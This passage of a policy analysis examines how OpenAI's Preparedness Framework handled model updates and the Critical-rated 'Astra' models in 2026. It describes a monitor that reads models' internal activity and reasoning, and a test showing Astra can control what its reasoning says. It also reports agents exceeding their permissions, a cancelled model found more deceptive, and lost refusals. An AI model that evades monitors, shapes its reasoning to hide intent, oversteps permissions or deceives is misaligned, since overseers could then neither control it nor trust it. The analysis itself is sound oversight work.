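If the model was already High, OpenAI would have relied on safeguards instead. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests. It may work just as well after the update, but the one request that gets through now gets more useful help. The remaining risk has risen, so OpenAI should at least check whether it is still acceptable. Version 2 is less clear on this case, because a Safeguards Report for High capability already exists.

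| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| What brings the update under review | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing report addresses | Reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds |
| Whether an expected increase counts | Unclear | Yes |
| Automated tests | Required if the framework covers the update | Optional, until OpenAI begins a full assessment |
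| Who receives the report | The Safety Advisory Group | The EU's AI Office, for models under EU law |
| Later review if staff do nothing now | None scheduled | A decision every six months, for the most capable models |

The new framework deals with this update better on paper, but in practice only if somebody tests the new version.

### Whether a six-month review is soon enough

A scheduled review is a natural way to catch small increases that add up over several updates. OpenAI would measure change "since the last update", which the Code makes clear means the last version of the report, so an increase that OpenAI considers too small to matter at one review still counts at the next.

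The main problem is that a six-month review can come too late. In the earlier example, a model starts at 50 and improves by 4 points with each update, so the fifth update reaches the threshold of 70. If OpenAI releases an update every eight weeks, the model is at 62 at the six-month review, and staff still have time to act. If it releases one every four weeks, the model reaches 70 after 20 weeks, about six weeks before the review. In this example, the review comes in time only if OpenAI releases fewer than five updates between reviews.

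The six-month review also depends on somebody measuring the change, but OpenAI doesn't say what evidence it will use, and the light-touch evaluations that would supply it are optional. The schedule applies only to the most capable models, so less capable ones may not get a review at all, even though OpenAI treats some of them, such as GPT-5.5 Instant, as High.

The one-month exception could apply often. Between GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If each counts as more capable than the last, a stronger model followed within 30 days on 118 of those 210 days, so a review on a random date would have had a 56 percent chance of falling under the exception. If review dates were independent, two reviews in a row would both have fallen under it about a third of the time.

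The Code requires a full assessment of each new model before release, so it makes sense to put effort into the new model instead of a report that will soon be out of date. The exception is harder to justify if customers keep using the old model for months after its successor arrives, or if the new release is late. OpenAI applies the exception when it "plans" a release, and it doesn't say that it will return to the old report if the plan changes.

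At this pace, many models will stop being OpenAI's best before they reach a six-month review. The longest gap between those releases was 77 days, less than half that time. Releases remained frequent in the autumn, when GPT-6 Astra came out in September and GPT-6 Cyber appeared on OpenAI's *Safety* news page on 5 November.

The six-month review is most useful for a model that OpenAI repeatedly updates under the same name while it remains among the most capable models. GPT-4o, which had five major updates in a year, could have benefited from one. When OpenAI releases new models in quick succession, the assessment before each release matters far more. OpenAI therefore still has to decide whether each release is a new model, which always needs that assessment, or an update, which may not.

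## Updates to models at the Critical level, August to December 2026

On 6 August 2026, the day it released a small update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in an unreleased model called Astra. It had never assigned that level to a model. Over the next fifteen weeks, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, released the model as GPT-6 Astra, cancelled one successor and released another.

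### From a first warning to a release in four weeks

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, based the conclusion on expert assessments and on tests from "the past few days". In the beta framework's worked example, staff had six months' warning that a model in training would become critical. OpenAI mentioned no such forecast for Astra, and its staff were already running the model internally.

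The strongest evidence came from tests in which experts gave Astra a goal, some research tools and the source code of widely used software. They supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. According to OpenAI, Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a browser and build an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then noticed that the browser build they had given Astra lacked some of the public version's security features, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that version. In a separate test, it took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

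Irregular's results were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Version 2's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI described successes against only a few. The rating was therefore partly precautionary, like several of OpenAI's earlier ones.

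Later evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) supports it. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. With safeguards switched off, both models broke into the network in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's blog post *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Although the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, AISI thought the result supported a Critical rating for both.

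OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September. It said the model was coming soon but declined to say when, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first public warning.

### Whether OpenAI halted development

Version 2's guideline for a Critical model was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, which may explain why it hadn't specified the safeguards in advance.

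OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra. It paused parts of it for different lengths of time:

- It stopped some frontier reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's, for two weeks.
- From 7 August, it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that a significant number of these workloads were still on hold.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.
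- It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

OpenAI later described the two-week pause as a response to the July attack on Hugging Face, so the pause would probably have happened regardless of Astra's rating.

OpenAI could argue that it followed the guideline, because "specified" is a weak requirement. The post announcing that Astra might be Critical also listed isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption of the model's weights and universal monitoring. If that list counts as specifying the safeguards, the required halt lasted less than a day. Otherwise, OpenAI kept training and testing a possibly Critical model while still working out how to protect it.

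A good argument for a partial pause is that staff can't test a model's safeguards or study its alignment without running it, so a total halt might have delayed the work needed to end it. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, but it also continued smaller-scale training and decided by itself which work was safe enough to resume. OpenAI didn't mention the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in its August posts.

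On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before it publicly confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level.

### The safeguards OpenAI released with Astra

OpenAI planned for two routes to severe harm: a criminal might use Astra for an attack, or Astra might attack something without permission.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more dangerous requests, applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and kept the filters it had built for GPT-5.6. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra by itself refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

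The main protections against unauthorised actions were better alignment and a new monitor. The monitor's first stage inspects the model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which read the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert is serious, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covered.

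OpenAI requires this monitoring for any model at least as capable as Sol, during all reinforcement learning and tests that use tools. This rule is better for frequent updates than footnote 6 of version 2 because it automatically covers a slightly improved Sol, so nobody has to decide whether the improvement was significant or unexpected.

One of the main safeguards for Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model, depends on reading the model's reasoning, which is less useful if the model can control what it writes there. In one test, OpenAI told models how to write their reasoning, for example in alternating upper and lower case. For reasoning of similar length, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, and OpenAI's monitors also check actions, but reading the reasoning had become a less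 reliable safeguard with Astra.

OpenAI's alignment results were encouraging. It built tests, modelled on the July attack, that tempted models to take a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, tried to take the shortcut in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, however, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that observing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The revision also clarified how the shortcut tests related to Astra's training, and both points would have been useful to readers on release day.

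The card shows who approved the release. It includes a public summary of the Safeguards Report and states that the report informed the SAG's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient.

### The promised rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment, but gave no date. It wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current framework, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. Axios described the work as a rewrite and noted that most of the framework dated from 2023.

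OpenAI was probably still using version 2 three months later. The GPT-6 Astra card repeats version 2's definition of Critical cybersecurity capability. The GPT-6.2 card, published on 17 November, uses the same three Tracked Categories and the same High and Critical levels. This isn't proof, because a revision that kept those categories and levels would produce similar ratings.

Meanwhile, OpenAI announced important rules in blog posts and system cards. *Safety overview* (2026) mentions alignment tests that can block a model from internal use. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after GPT-6.2, describes the safeguards at each stage, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release. OpenAI also wrote there that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

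That post covers much of what OpenAI wants to bring together in the new framework. But a company can drop a practice described in a blog post more easily than a commitment in its framework. California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow the framework they publish, may not cover rules they announce elsewhere.

The rewrite also matters because version 2 has no cybersecurity level above Critical, which Astra has already reached. Read literally, the general test requires a new assessment only if an update might reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. Astra already has a report for the Critical cybersecurity threshold, so an update that made it twice as good at hacking would not require a new assessment unless the update might also cross a threshold in biology or AI self-improvement.

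OpenAI could still cover such an update by calling it a new frontier model or deciding that the old report no longer addressed its risks. But the framework is least explicit about updates to the most dangerous models. A better rule would require a new Safeguards Report whenever a Critical model becomes materially more capable, even if it crosses no new threshold.

### GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and a new use for Astra

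On 22 September, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It described their safety testing in an appendix to Astra's card but carried over their ratings and safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Both stayed High in biology and cybersecurity and below High in AI self-improvement.

OpenAI tested both models again in all three categories. In cybersecurity, GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the SAG concluded that it had enough evidence to recommend rating both new models below Critical. That made it reasonable to reuse the GPT-5.6 safeguards instead of Astra's stricter ones.

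In biology, each model passed two of the four indicative thresholds for High. In August, OpenAI had mentioned a majority rule for some of its biology tests, and two of four is not a majority. It still kept the High rating, which is the safer choice when earlier models in the same line were already High.

OpenAI ran the Critical biology tests on Sol but not on Luna, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test. This is a better reason than the one OpenAI gave in August, when it skipped the self-improvement tests based on general intelligence scores. This time OpenAI compared the models' biology scores, and the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken the Critical tests.

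OpenAI also remeasured how often the models refused dangerous requests, with mixed results. On the most severe biology requests, the share of safe responses rose from 94.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8 percent for GPT-6 Sol. On cybersecurity requests in ordinary chats, the safe share fell from 98.3 to 95.7 percent, so unsafe responses became about two and a half times as common. OpenAI called the cybersecurity declines modest and said its filters provide further protection. But a claim that an update has "the same safeguards" can be only partly true, because the filters may be the same while the model refuses different requests.

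A week later, OpenAI launched "dots", agents powered by the existing Astra model. They work continuously, each with its own cloud computer, and follow up by email or text message. Under version 2 of the framework, a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model can require a new assessment even if the model stays the same.

OpenAI added another appendix to Astra's card, focused on what had changed. In one test, a dot completed a series of related tasks and had to work out what it was allowed to do in each. It moderately overstepped its permissions in 8.6 percent of cases when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 percent when there were ten. OpenAI saw no severe violations, but moderate ones became more common as the work got longer, which a test of single tasks would have missed.

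### GPT-6.1 Astra and the October documents

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said it fell short of the company's standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

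Version 2's thresholds would not have detected a decline in honesty, because they are based on what a model can do, and a model can become less honest without becoming more capable. If GPT-6.1 Astra had the same skills as GPT-6 Astra, it would have received the same ratings.

The framework still offered another way to stop the release. OpenAI had counted Astra's good alignment as one of the safeguards that made its release acceptable. If the next version was less aligned, that safeguard was weaker, and the SAG could have found that the remaining protections no longer sufficiently minimised the risk. But this would have worked only if staff had reopened the Safeguards Report, which the framework doesn't clearly require for an update that crosses no new threshold.

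OpenAI may have used that process or a separate alignment standard. Either way, it kept its promise, made after the GPT-4o episode in 2025, that behavioural problems could block a launch. The stakes were far higher this time because the cancelled release, GPT-6.1 Astra, was the planned successor to a model that could break into well-protected systems.

Some risk remains after a public release is cancelled. For a Critical model, OpenAI's own analysis includes unauthorised actions during development, so a badly aligned version needs strict controls for as long as staff keep running it. Outsiders also learn less about a cancelled model than a released one, because OpenAI promises a public account of its testing only for major deployments. Version 2 therefore didn't require OpenAI to explain how GPT-6.1 Astra had failed or what score would have been good enough.

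OpenAI continued to release other models. It updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna in October and gave the update its own card, as it had for GPT-5.6 in August. It published an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, which shared a version number with the cancelled model.

OpenAI published another addendum on 30 October for GPT-Rosalind-6, the new version of its life sciences model. It tested the model on the four Critical biology tests it had used for Astra, as well as on easier ones. Biology is the obvious priority for such a model, but the addendum also has sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, which makes it more thorough than some of OpenAI's addenda from 2025. As one of the safeguards, OpenAI restricts the model to trusted users.

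### GPT-6.2 and the jump to new levels

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Each model reached a level that its predecessor in the GPT-6 release had not, although the version number suggests a modest revision. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported the new ratings. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasised better professional work, coding and computer use at a lower cost.

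| Model | Release | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Critical | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | Critical | High | Below High |

GPT-6 Astra had already come fairly close to High in AI self-improvement. It solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research (78.05 percent), which OpenAI placed below its unpublished threshold for High. The threshold was therefore at most nine bugs away, so staff had good reason to expect that the next version might cross it.

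Version 2's example about incremental updates covers only "unexpectedly significant" increases. If staff had classed GPT-6.2 Astra as an incremental update, they could have argued that the example didn't apply because the model's improvement was significant but expected. The problem didn't arise, because OpenAI presented the model as its "new frontier model" and wrote a full system card, but staff couldn't have told from the number 6.2 which treatment the model needed.

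The rating may also affect how often OpenAI has to make such decisions. If a model substantially speeds up OpenAI's research, it should help the company produce improved models sooner. Safety staff would then have less time to assess each one, unless the same models also speed up testing.

GPT-6.2 Sol's change of rating is just as striking, because OpenAI describes Sol as the "go-to model for everyday work". In September, OpenAI had found GPT-6 Sol no better at cybersecurity than its predecessor and reused the GPT-5.6 safeguards. Eight weeks later, it rated the next numbered version of Sol as Critical. If OpenAI had carried over the September assessment instead of testing again, a Critical model would have had safeguards meant for a High one.

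OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 reflected the new ratings. The GPT-6.2 card has sections on internal deployment and on each Tracked Category. Mowshowitz also lists a part on how a high capability for AI self-improvement could lead to harm. OpenAI also added exploratory biology tests. Turner describes one that grades the originality of a model's methods separately from their accuracy, and another in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run a simulated laboratory.

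### The refusals that disappeared

SecureBio assessed GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October to 13 November. With the external biological filters off, an early version refused almost no requests for help evading the checks on DNA orders, unlike earlier models.

SecureBio found that the early version sometimes replaced a dangerous DNA sequence in a request with a harmless one, but still explained how to evade the checks. The substitution reduces the immediate danger, but someone could apply the same method to a dangerous sequence.

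SecureBio's capability tests could not have exposed the problem. SecureBio tested four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards, including one with none, and all scored between about 59 and 62 percent on its virology test. The test counts only the questions a model answers, so it is meant to give similar results whether or not a model refuses dangerous requests. An update can therefore remove a safeguard that made the model's capability rating acceptable without changing the rating.

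In the versions with OpenAI's full production safeguards, external filters blocked every request throughout the assessment, so ordinary users would have been protected even if OpenAI had released the early version. But SecureBio pointed out that attackers may get past the filters, and that OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers. In both cases, the next safeguard is the model's own refusals.

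The loss could let many more dangerous requests succeed, even if the filters work as well as before. Suppose the filters miss 100 out of 10,000 dangerous requests. If the model refuses 98 percent of those 100, it answers 2. If it refuses only 2.1 percent, as the early version did, it answers about 98, nearly fifty times as many.

OpenAI could correct the model before release because it had given SecureBio access 22 days in advance. The company reported no outside biology assessment of the August update to GPT-5.6, so if that update had lost its refusals in the same way, OpenAI's own staff would have had to notice the problem.
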